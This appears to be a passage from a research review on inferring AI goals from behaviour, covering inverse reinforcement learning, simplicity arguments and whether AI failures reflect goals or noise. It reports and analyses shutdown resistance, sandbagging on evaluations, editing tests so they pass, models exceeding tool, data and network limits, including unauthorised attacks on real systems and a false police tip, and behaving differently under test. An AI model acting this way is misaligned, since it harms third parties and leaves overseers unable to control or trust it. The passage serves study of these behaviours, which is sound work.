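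They also object to the assumption that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which most IRL problems violate. This accounts for much of the disagreement about discount factors. In the kiosk example, two goals fit equally well, and the observer went wrong by choosing the strange one. An observer who infers a single number has no such choice to make. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but treat ambiguity as a separate problem from model error. In the kiosk example, the two problems interact. With the right discount factor, the strange goal would no longer have fitted the courier's behaviour. Every goal that did fit would have ranked all policies correctly, so the remaining ambiguity would have been harmless.

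Skalse and Abate's remaining objection is that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition and Hong and colleagues do not establish when to expect it. The 3-by-3 grid supports this objection, since the task is simple and its agent behaves naturally.

The theorems show that an observer who considers every possible reward function has no guarantee against large errors, even with a very accurate model, but they don't show that such errors are common. Hong and colleagues give good reason to think that better models help when the observer knows what kind of thing the agent wants and only has to estimate a few numbers. Someone trying to discover what an agent wants in the first place is closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe.

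### Whether simplicity can separate a goal from a bias

Both analyses assume that the observer has already chosen a behavioural model. An observer might instead try to infer the model and the goal together, using Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to choose the combination. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this doesn't work.

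Here, "planner" means the rule that turns an agent's reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases. Suppose an observer knows exactly what a courier does in every situation. Each of the following combinations of planner and reward function predicts this behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else |
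| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: follows the courier's policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

The same construction works with more realistic explanations. Suppose a planner p with reward R explains the behaviour. A second planner, which responds to any reward as p would respond to its negative, produces the same behaviour when given −R. A courier who wants bread and plans fairly well behaves exactly like one who hates bread and plans so badly that he always ends up with it. Watching the courier in more environments would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

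Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are enough to compute the policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The combinations in the table add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more lines, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

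Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account would be more complex than the ones in the table, even for an observer who already knows the policy. It would have to specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when they hear the arguments. They say this part of their case is a conjecture, and the result about reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

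Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three combinations in the table, but an observer could still meet this requirement by using one combination in some states and another in the rest.

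One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. The history of the universe can also be divided absurdly, into a law of nature that allows only that exact history and an empty starting condition. By the argument's reasoning, this division is about as simple as the real laws and starting conditions. So either simplicity alone is not enough to establish the laws of physics, or the argument leaves out something that scientists rely on. The comparison is fair, but a wrong division is more harmful in goal inference. An assistant that infers −R instead of R will work against the person it is trying to help, whereas two descriptions of the same history make the same predictions about it.

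It is also possible that the simplest program that predicts a person contains no reward function. Preferring simpler programs would then help us predict what the person will do, but not infer what they want.

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour, rather than that goal inference is hopeless. They call these normative assumptions, because they are partly about what counts as a reasonable choice. The Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β assumes that better actions are more likely, which excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners from the start. The planner-learning experiments described earlier also needed a normative assumption, either known rewards for some tasks or a planner that starts close to optimal.

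*Supervised Reward Inference* (February 2025) learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming a model. This avoids the impossibility result because the examples come with the right rewards. But someone must already know those rewards, and the new demonstrators must behave like the ones in the examples.

Another option is to look at how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and think his hand is stronger because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but either could explain the call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether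 it calls when those chances are high or low. But this works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

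## AI malfunctions mistaken for goals

Suppose a booking assistant built on a language model is told to find the cheapest flight. It books airline A five times in a row, although airline B was cheaper every time. An observer compares two possible goals. The first gives the cheapest flight a value of 1 and any other flight 0, and the second gives a flight with A a value of 1 and any other flight 0. At β = 2, the five bookings favour the second goal by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, so the assistant appears to be promoting airline A. But any of the faults below could have produced the same bookings.

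| What went wrong | The observer's mistake |
|---|---|
| The search tool shows ten flights, and B's is the eleventh | Listing an option the assistant never saw |
| The assistant is using last week's prices, when A was cheaper | Assuming that its beliefs are correct |
| B's payment page rejects the assistant's form | Overrating its abilities |
| The assistant takes the first flight on the list, which is usually A's | Treating a fixed habit as five independent choices |
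| The assistant compares prices carelessly and happened to pick A five times | Setting β too high |

Observing more bookings will correct the error only if carelessness caused it, because the other faults keep producing bookings with A. Running more copies of the assistant does not help either, since they share training, tools and instructions. If the search tool hides B from one copy, it hides B from all of them, so a thousand bookings are hardly better evidence than one.

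In real cases nobody supplies the left-hand column, so people have to work out what went wrong from the behaviour and whatever else they can test.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a small, fairly well-controlled case. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Fewer than 3% of its moves were mistakes, but 75% of those mistakes took it towards the key. On an open grid, about half of the possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square, so random mistakes would probably have taken it towards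 the key less often.

Another version had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs.

An observer who fits the Boltzmann-rational model to these runs can work out what the key seems to be worth. The two paths differ only in the key, so if its value is k,

exp(βk) = 0.673 / 0.327 = 2.06

and βk is 0.72. To express this in moves, we can go back to the grid with the missing door and treat each run as one choice between the direct route and a detour past the key. A pickup rate of 17% means that β times the difference between k and the cost of the detour is ln(0.17/0.83), or −1.59. The detour therefore costs 2.31 on the same scale, and the key is worth 31% of that. If the detour takes two extra moves, the agent appears to value a useless key at about 0.6 of a move.

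This figure is rough. It assumes the same β on both grids, although the agent's moves were optimal 97% of the time on one and 76% on the other. Nearly 30% of runs on the two-path grid also failed to reach the goal, so in some of the runs without the key, the agent may not have chosen the other path.

Over 100 runs, a value of 0.72 predicts the agent's paths better than assuming the agent is indifferent, by about 6 nats, or a likelihood ratio of roughly 400 to 1. But the agent might have favoured that path even without a key on it. The researchers ran a matching grid without the key but do not report how often the agent took the same path there. If it did so 60% of the time, the key accounts for only 0.32 of the 0.72. They report that paths with and without the key overlapped by 66% on average, and take this as a sign that the key changed the agent's behaviour. But the model samples its answers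 at random, so two runs on the same grid may also differ, and without knowing how much they overlap, it's hard to tell whether the key had an effect.

One of the study's tests seems to rule out a preference for one path. The researchers took 300 ordinary grids, without keys, and made four changes that kept the difficulty the same: reflecting the grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these significantly affected how often the agent's moves were optimal, how varied they were, or how far they were from the optimal policy. So the agent's mistakes do not come from, say, a dislike of heading north, which a careless observer might have reported as a goal. However, an agent that always goes right when two moves are equally good would score about the same before and after a reflection. The test therefore doesn't show how this agent breaks ties,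 and in CliffWorld a consistent way of breaking ties looked like a narrower goal.

If the key did attract the agent, it may have been as a distraction. The researchers guess that the model learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes interferes with the task in the prompt. The fitted choice model can represent a distraction only as a value for k, but an agent that wants keys should behave differently in other tests from one that is distracted by them. An agent that wants keys should weigh them against the length of the detour, so with the values above, doubling that length should cut the pickup rate from 17% to about 2%. It should also want the key just as much if the map marks it with an unfamiliar symbol that the prompt explains. A distracted agent might ignore the unfamiliar symbol, and might still be drawn to a familiar key whenever it passes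 near one, however long the detour.

Another possibility is that the agent falsely believed it would need the key later, since the prompt included an explanation of keys and doors. In that case, its only goal was to reach the goal square, and picking up the key was sensible given that belief.

Lack of skill is a less likely explanation, because the agent performed the harder task with the door perfectly. Everitt and colleagues recommend this kind of separate measure of ability.

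The researchers also tried to test directly whether false beliefs explained the agent's mistakes in general. They trained probes to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activations, then checked whether its mistakes would have been good moves on that map. On average, 57.9% would have been, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and aren't evidence that the agent was pursuing another goal. But the average makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the maze-like grids, where mistakes were most common, the figure was only 37.4%, and a map that pointed in a random direction would match at least a quarter of mistakes by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the probes probably missed some of the model's information about the grid.

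### What the models were told about shutting down

Whether gpt-oss-20b has the goal of getting the key matters little, because the key is harmless. A 2025 dispute raised the same question with more at stake. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave language models a series of simple maths problems, told them that the computer might shut down before they had finished, and asked them to allow this. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 failed to comply in 7 of 100 runs. When the researchers left out the request, o3 failed to allow the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

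Palisade called this shutdown resistance. Its researchers suggested that training on maths and coding problems might reward models for getting past obstacles more than for following instructions. A more alarming interpretation was that the models wanted to keep running.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that the prompt did not make clear which took priority. When they rewrote the prompt so that allowing the shutdown explicitly took priority, even if problems were left unfinished, the models they tested complied every time.

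The first observers may have misjudged what the agent believed its task was. An agent that wants only to follow instructions, but thinks finishing the problems matters more than allowing shutdown, will sometimes fail to comply even if it places no value on staying switched on. If self-preservation had kept o3's failure rate at 7% regardless of the wording, the probability of 100 compliant runs in a row would have been less than one in a thousand.

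But a model could have a preference for staying on and still respond to wording. Adding the original request cut non-compliance with the shutdown from 79% to 7%, which reduced the odds of non-compliance by a factor of 50. In a Boltzmann-rational model, the request therefore added 3.9/β to the value of complying. A firmer instruction could add more and bring non-compliance close to zero without changing a weak preference for staying on. The DeepMind result shows that any such preference was easy to override in this setting, but it does not rule one out.

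In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade's Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish responded by testing more models and varying how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Wording made a large difference, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda had argued, but some models still sometimes failed to comply with explicit instructions. The models were less likely to comply when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is hard to explain by ambiguity, because developers generally intend the system prompt to have more authority.

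Ambiguity probably explains much of the original result but not all of the later ones. The remaining failures are still poor evidence of self-preservation, because a model too intent on finishing its problems would also produce them. Non-compliance also depended on how much the prompt emphasised self-preservation. This would be expected of a model with a survival goal, but also of one trained on a lot of fiction in which computers refuse to be switched off. In the second case, the prompt would act like the key, as a familiar cue that triggers a familiar behaviour. A useful test would be to announce the shutdown after the last problem, when a model intent only on completing its task would have no reason to object.

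### The options that Claude passed over

The observer usually has less control outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models exploited flaws in other organisations' software, submitted forms they should not have, or got around limits on data and tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

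Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the most widely reported case. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form. At first, this looks like an attempt to deceive the police.

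The model could have written the example without sending it, an option most people would think of. If the observer lists that option and assumes the model understood that a real police department would read the message, sending it suggests that the model wanted to mislead someone. According to Anthropic, the model was apparently just producing example content, though the company says its view of these cases may change. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention forms. A model that took this as a complete list of what to avoid might not have distinguished between writing the tip and sending it.

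The page contained no description of a suspect, so the tip looks like stock wording for such a form rather than a lie made up for this case. The empty contact fields are weaker evidence for this reading, because a model told not to enter personal data would leave them blank, and so would someone sending a false tip. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, also reports another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. The instructions in that case included the option to stop, so an incomplete list of prohibitions can't fully explain both cases.

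Anthropic describes most of the cases as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete the task as given. Claude could have stopped and reported the problem instead. An observer who sees a model repeatedly obtain access to restricted data instead of stopping may conclude that it wants access. This error follows from MacDermott and colleagues' result about intermediate states. When the only way left to finish a task runs through restricted data, "wants access" will score at least as well as "wants to finish the task", even if the model has no other use for access.

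Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report, observes that in all four groups of cases the models were moving towards completing the task. When one tool failed they looked for another, and when a practice form would not open they went to the real one. Park gives reinforcement learning, through which models learn many of their skills, as a possible cause. If a flawed training environment rewards getting around a restriction, the model may do the same elsewhere. Such a model might hardly consider stopping, or might consider it and rate it badly, and an observer could not tell which from its actions alone. Anthropic thinks that stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have prevented some of the failures, and adds that real users give models ambiguous tasks every day.

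How people find such cases also affects what the cases are evidence for. Park notes that Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model has two options and takes the harmful one in 1 run out of 1,000. If the observer's β and reward values match that rate, the harmful run favours a harmful goal by 999 to 1, and each of the other 999 runs favours the assigned goal by the same amount. Someone who reads only the harmful run, because it made the news, will draw the opposite conclusion from someone who reads all 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 could still cause a lot of damage in a widely used system, but it is weak evidence that the system is trying to cause damage.

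### When a false belief is too convenient an explanation

Such cases are not always innocent misunderstandings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation, Anthropic concluded that they had mistaken the real targets they attacked for part of the exercise.

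In September 2026 Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had returned to points in the incident records, changed the evidence the model saw, and let it continue from there.

| Model | Its apparent belief | What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems were simulated | Made it clearer that they were real | Acknowledged more risk of harm, but behaved much as before |
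| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Went ahead significantly less often |

A false belief about permission seems to explain part of what Opus 4.7 did. The belief in a simulation explains much less of what Mythos 5 did, since weakening that belief made little difference. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

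An observer who knew only that both models had attacked real systems would have inferred the same goal for both, while one who relied on their stated reasoning would have excused Mythos 5 too readily. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents of a goal beyond the assigned task, and attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness. On that account the models had no hidden plan against those companies, but recklessness still describes how a model weighs harm to others against finishing its work. A reward function for the models would have to give that harm a low weight, and this part of the inferred goal would be real.

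### Whether to name a goal at all

Some critics think that researchers attribute goals to AI systems too readily. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers then credited apes with sentences on the basis of striking anecdotes. Later analysis suggested that one famous chimpanzee, Nim, had mostly been responding to cues from his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming likewise relies on anecdotes, describes systems in human terms without enough reason, and often lacks a clear hypothesis or a control condition.

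The criticism applies more to some of the cases above than to others. The police tip is an anecdote, so it can't show what the model would have done under slightly different instructions. The shutdown experiments improved once researchers on both sides began varying the wording. The key study had a control grid but lacked the one figure that would have made the comparison useful.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more radical objection. They think any measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, two mice compete for the same piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse has to model the second, which may be modelling the first, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. An AI system that fails a test in front of people who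 could retrain it presents the same problem, because the failure might be strategic or unintended.

In another of their examples, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Similarly, nobody would say that a program wants to crash if it crashes whatever it does. As in the maze without cheese, the behaviour contains no evidence either way, and an observer can report that. The bluffing mouse is harder. Still, an impractical calculation can have a right answer, and by changing what the model knew and watching what happened, the experiments on Opus 4.7 made progress without solving it.

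A defender of goal attribution can reply, following Dennett, that a label may be useful even if it is wrong. Someone responsible for a company's servers cares more about what a model will do than about why. "Wants access" is probably a spurious goal for Claude, but it correctly predicts that a model will look for a way round a restriction that blocks its task, so a monitor built on that assumption would watch the right places. The same prediction can be made without mentioning a goal. In a simulated exercise modelled on one of the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and that two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Those figures are useful whatever the explanation for the behaviour.

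This reply works best for situations like the ones the goal was inferred from, because a spurious goal tends to predict behaviour there and to fail where the real cause would produce different behaviour. "Wants to keep running" predicted some of o3's behaviour under the original wording, but someone who relied on it would have wrongly expected the model to keep failing to comply under the clearer wording that Rajamanoharan and Nanda used. "Wants access" predicts that a model will seek restricted data even when its task doesn't require any, and the incidents don't support that prediction.

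Whether people attribute the behaviour to a goal or a malfunction also affects how they respond. If the booking assistant has the goal of promoting airline A, the company should stop using it, because it will probably find other ways to favour A. If the search tool is hiding the eleventh flight, the company can fix the problem by showing a longer list. A company that mistook this malfunction for a goal might replace the model, connect the new one to the same search tool, and see it appear to promote airline A too.

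## AI goals mistaken for noise

An observer can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real goal as noise. Suppose a company tells its purchasing assistant to buy the cheaper of two products and records 100 orders. In 90 of them, the assistant buys the cheaper product 88 times and the more expensive one twice. In the other ten, the more expensive product comes from the assistant's own developer, and the assistant buys it every time.

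| Orders | A | B | Error rate | Best-fitting β for the goal of buying A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 88 | 12 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 90 ordinary | 88 | 2 | 2% | 3.8 |
| 10 special | 0 | 10 | 100% | −∞ |

Someone who fits a single β to all the orders will conclude that the assistant wants the cheaper product and is a little careless, and will miss that it chose B in all ten orders where its developer sells B. The fitted model gives each choice of B a probability of 0.12, so it gives those ten choices a probability of 0.12¹⁰. A consistent preference for B in those orders gives them a probability of 1, which makes them about 1.6 billion times more likely. The fitted β doesn't reflect this pattern because it depends only on the totals, and would be the same if the 12 choices of B were scattered at random. The pattern doesn't show why the assistant buys from its developer, since a faulty price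 feed for those products could produce the same record.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* reports a similar case. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 chose a correct action in 88.4% of nearly 20,000 situations, so its overall error rate was also about 12%. It did worst on customer-service tasks, where it was correct 70.9% of the time. When it should have used a tool on those tasks, usually to make a change the user had just confirmed, it wrote back to the user in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. These two mistakes account for 80% of its customer-service errors. Four other models wrote back in only 2.8 to 7.0% of such cases, but they were less accurate than GPT-6.1 when writing back was correct. The researchers describe GPT-6.1's pattern as a preference for caution, which would be treated as noise in a model with a single β.

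### Choosing the split after seeing the data

The figure of 1.6 billion holds only if the observer had a reason to separate those ten orders before looking at the choices. Otherwise, the observer could get the same figure from pure noise by picking ten of the twelve orders where the assistant bought B and treating them as a separate group.

One remedy is to discount the evidence according to how many groupings the observer considers. If the observer tries 50 ways of dividing the orders, such as by supplier, weekday or price, and considers each equally likely in advance, the odds fall to 32 million to one. But if any ten of the 100 orders might be special, there are about 17 trillion possible groups, and 66 of them fit equally well. The evidence that any special group exists is then only about 2 to 1, even counting the better fit in the 90 ordinary orders.

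Another remedy is to test the split on new data. Suppose the observer decides that the developer's products are the special case, and the assistant then picks B in five new orders for those products. Under the pooled model, the probability of that result is about 1 in 40,000.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* takes similar precautions. The researchers fixed the situations and correct answers before the analysis, then checked whether 14 fairly accurate models made mistakes in the same situations. They counted a mistake only if the model had answered every factual question about the situation correctly. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they shuffled each model's mistakes among similar situations. All 14 models went wrong in the same 141 situations, compared with none expected by chance. The researchers also repeated tests on situations they generated later.

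### Goals that are unmeasured or poorly pursued

An observer can split the data only by recorded variables. Suppose a courier always walks on the shady side of the street, but the record shows only which side the courier took, not where the shade was. If each side is shady half the time, the choices look random. If the record included the shade, 20 trips, all on the shady side, would be about a million times as likely under a preference for shade as under random choice.

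*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) calculates β for the same recorded pushes on a robot arm while varying the features in the robot's model. Removing a feature can make a deliberate push look like noise. Bobu and colleagues warn that if a wrong goal explains the behaviour fairly well, the unexplained part may look like slight noise.

Low skill can also hide a goal. Suppose the purchasing assistant tries to buy whichever product earns its developer more, but identifies that product only 55% of the time. An observer would need about 600 orders, on average, for the evidence to favour this goal over random choice by 20 to 1. If the assistant's accuracy rose to 90%, about eight orders would be enough. A goal that nobody could detect in a weak model might therefore become obvious in a stronger one. By measuring skill separately, as Everitt and colleagues do, an observer can estimate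 how strong a signal to expect.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares how models from 11 families use tools across repeated attempts at the same task. Their approach varied most on tasks where they sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which the paper attributes to random drift away from methods that work. It varied less on tasks where they always failed, which the paper interprets as a lack of ability, though a model that always fails could also be failing on purpose.

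### Failing on purpose

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 critique of research on scheming, summarises two studies of deliberate underperformance. In one, a model was told to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it missed questions that it otherwise answered correctly. In the other, a model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Both studies gave the model a reason to fail, so they show that models can underperform on purpose but not how often they do so without prompting.

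A score below chance, like that of the agent that got only one answer in ten right, suggests that a model could answer more questions correctly. Neuropsychologists use such scores to detect people who exaggerate their impairments. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this method on small language models instructed to underperform, but the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), examines this behaviour in Llama-3-8B.

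If the correct answers to four-option questions are spread evenly, always choosing the same position scores 25%, the same as random guessing would on average. Shuffling the options would reveal the habit, but not whether it was deliberate, because a model that doesn't know the answers may favour a position too. According to the follow-up, a more sophisticated model could in principle imitate both the accuracy and the pattern of answers that an observer would expect.

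A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that such awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In the purchasing example, this would be like testing the assistant only on ordinary orders. Its error rate would be 2%, and no analysis of those orders could show what it does with the others.

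### Separating bias from variance

In a paper from January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

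Suppose a model answers the same two-option question many times and is wrong 12% of the time. If we write the correct answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), the average answer is (0.88, 0.12). The squared bias is 0.12² + 0.12² = 0.029 and the variance is 0.211, so variance makes up 88% of the error. If the model is always wrong, variance makes up none of the error.

Treating all 100 of the purchasing assistant's orders as answers to one question also gives a variance share of 88%. Analysing the ordinary and special orders separately reduces the share to 16%, because the special orders then contribute only bias. The measure can therefore detect a consistent preference that a single β misses, as long as whatever triggers the preference stays the same each time the question is repeated.

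The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They covered GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing real software) and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. For SWE-bench, the researchers scored each attempt by which software tests it passed.

| What changes | Effect on variance's share of the error |
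|---|---|
| Task takes more reasoning or more actions | Rises in all the main settings |
| Model reasons longer than usual on the same question | Rises sharply, with little change in accuracy |
| Developers' settings allow more reasoning | Falls slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Researchers average several answers | Falls, because variance shrinks in proportion to the number averaged |
| Model is larger, on easy questions | Falls |
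| Model is larger, on the hardest questions | Stays level or rises, but the trend is noisy |

The last two rows come from Qwen3, with questions grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. Bias fell at a similar rate in each group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 did not on the hardest MMLU questions.

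In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks had 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and each took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

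They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. They also think this makes it relatively more important to study badly specified training goals, which would produce consistent errors.

### Why variance does not rule out a goal

The variance share does not show whether an agent has a goal. The table gives the squared-error calculation for simple agents that repeatedly answer four-option questions whose options are always in the same order.

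| Agent | Average error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 1.50 | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 1.50 | 0% |
| Knows the answer but deliberately picks one of the three wrong options at random | 2.00 | 33% |
| Tries to answer correctly but slips 12% of the time | 0.24 | 92% |
| Deliberately answers wrongly on a random 12% of occasions | 0.24 | 92% |

The last two agents have opposite intentions when they fail, but the measure cannot distinguish them. The agent that always avoids the correct answer has a lower variance share than the guesser, but a third of its error still counts as variance because it has no preference among the wrong options. Randomising can be the best way to pursue a goal. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed out that perfect players of games such as rock-paper-scissors would seem highly incoherent because they have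 to be unpredictable.

Variance can also come from consistent responses to changing circumstances. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers varied the example questions shown before each test question, so a model that always reacted in the same way to something in those examples would add to the variance. In the experiment with small networks, the variance came from differences between starting points, because the researchers did not sample steps randomly. They had trained every network on the same objective, so high variance was compatible with having learned a single target.

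### Consistent errors without a goal

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, all 14 models failed in the same 141 situations, which shows that errors can be consistent without an obvious rival goal. To investigate such errors, the researchers built simpler situations in which the model had a list of four rules and had to apply the first one whose condition was true.

JEV again read the facts almost perfectly but chose the correct action only 79.1% of the time. In 125 of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule whose condition was also true, and in 103 it reacted to a true fact that none of the rules mentioned. Adding JEV's own answers about the facts to the question raised its accuracy to 96.8%. If JEV's goals had favored the wrong actions, adding those answers should not have changed its choices. A failure to combine facts scattered through a long record better explains the errors.

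Some apparent errors may not be errors. The researchers worked out the consequences of each "wrong" choice in three simulated environments and found that 5% to 42% of these choices were as good as the official answer, depending on the model and environment.

### What the critics dispute

The main published criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI* is RobertM's post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM objects that "incoherence" normally means something much broader than the share of error due to variance. A co-author of the paper agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

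RobertM also argues that the paper overstates the effect of model size, because variance's share of the error stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. Co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein replies that this share rose clearly in two of three settings and that the third was mixed. But those two were the experiment with small networks and a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, organisms, humans and organisations by either intelligence or coherence. The results for language models were mixed, so they support only the more modest claim that greater size does not reliably make errors more consistent.

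Another objection is that being unable to do something differs from being disposed not to do it. The smallest networks failed to reach the lowest point because they could not follow the program they were imitating, so their bias is not evidence of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein questions the distinction and argues that measured trends in small systems often predict the behaviour of much larger ones. Such trends may predict the amounts of bias and variance in larger systems, but bias caused by inability is still not evidence about goals.

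RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about what a high variance share would mean for a very capable system. RobertM imagines a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why that should be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein answers that any unintended goal would then be less likely to stay the same between copies of the system or over time. This reply is reasonable if the tests include the situations that matter. Tests that leave out the purchasing assistant's ten special orders will show hardly any bias, even though the assistant's preference in those orders never changes.

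The same issue arises with deceptive systems. RobertM says the paper largely assumes them away, while Sohl-Dickstein says they would show up as bias because they consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. However, the bias would show up only if the researchers measured that outcome. The revised blog post about the paper acknowledges that the paper's method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can establish about hidden objectives.

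A commenter who defended the study argued that it is still relevant to the theory that AI systems will become very capable before they acquire the right goals. Such a system should usually fail consistently, because it would know how to achieve its wrong goal and would seldom benefit from acting at random. If failures were mostly inconsistent, that would count against the theory. The argument is sound, but the evidence from these tests is weak because the models had little opportunity to pursue a goal of their own.

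*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that errors are less consistent when reasoning is longer, but suggests that this could be a property of the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two answers, while longer arguments can lead to more. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question does not rule out this explanation. The pattern may still help predict what errors will look like.

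The post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the variance combines three problems: losing track of important information, failing to look for it, and having poorly calibrated values. It proposes repeating the failed tasks while either restating the information just before the decision or giving the model an explicit way to ask for more. Any remaining failures would suggest poorly calibrated values. The post predicts that few would remain, but doesn't report running the test. JEV's improvement after seeing its own answers fits that prediction, although JEV is a different kind of model and was tested on tasks where values mattered little.

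## Testing the model before reporting a goal

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair five faulty functions, each with a failing test. For each function, the agent can attempt a fix, edit the test, or stop and report the problem. It edits the test all five times. An observer wants to know whether the agent's goal is working code or passing tests, and sets β to 3.

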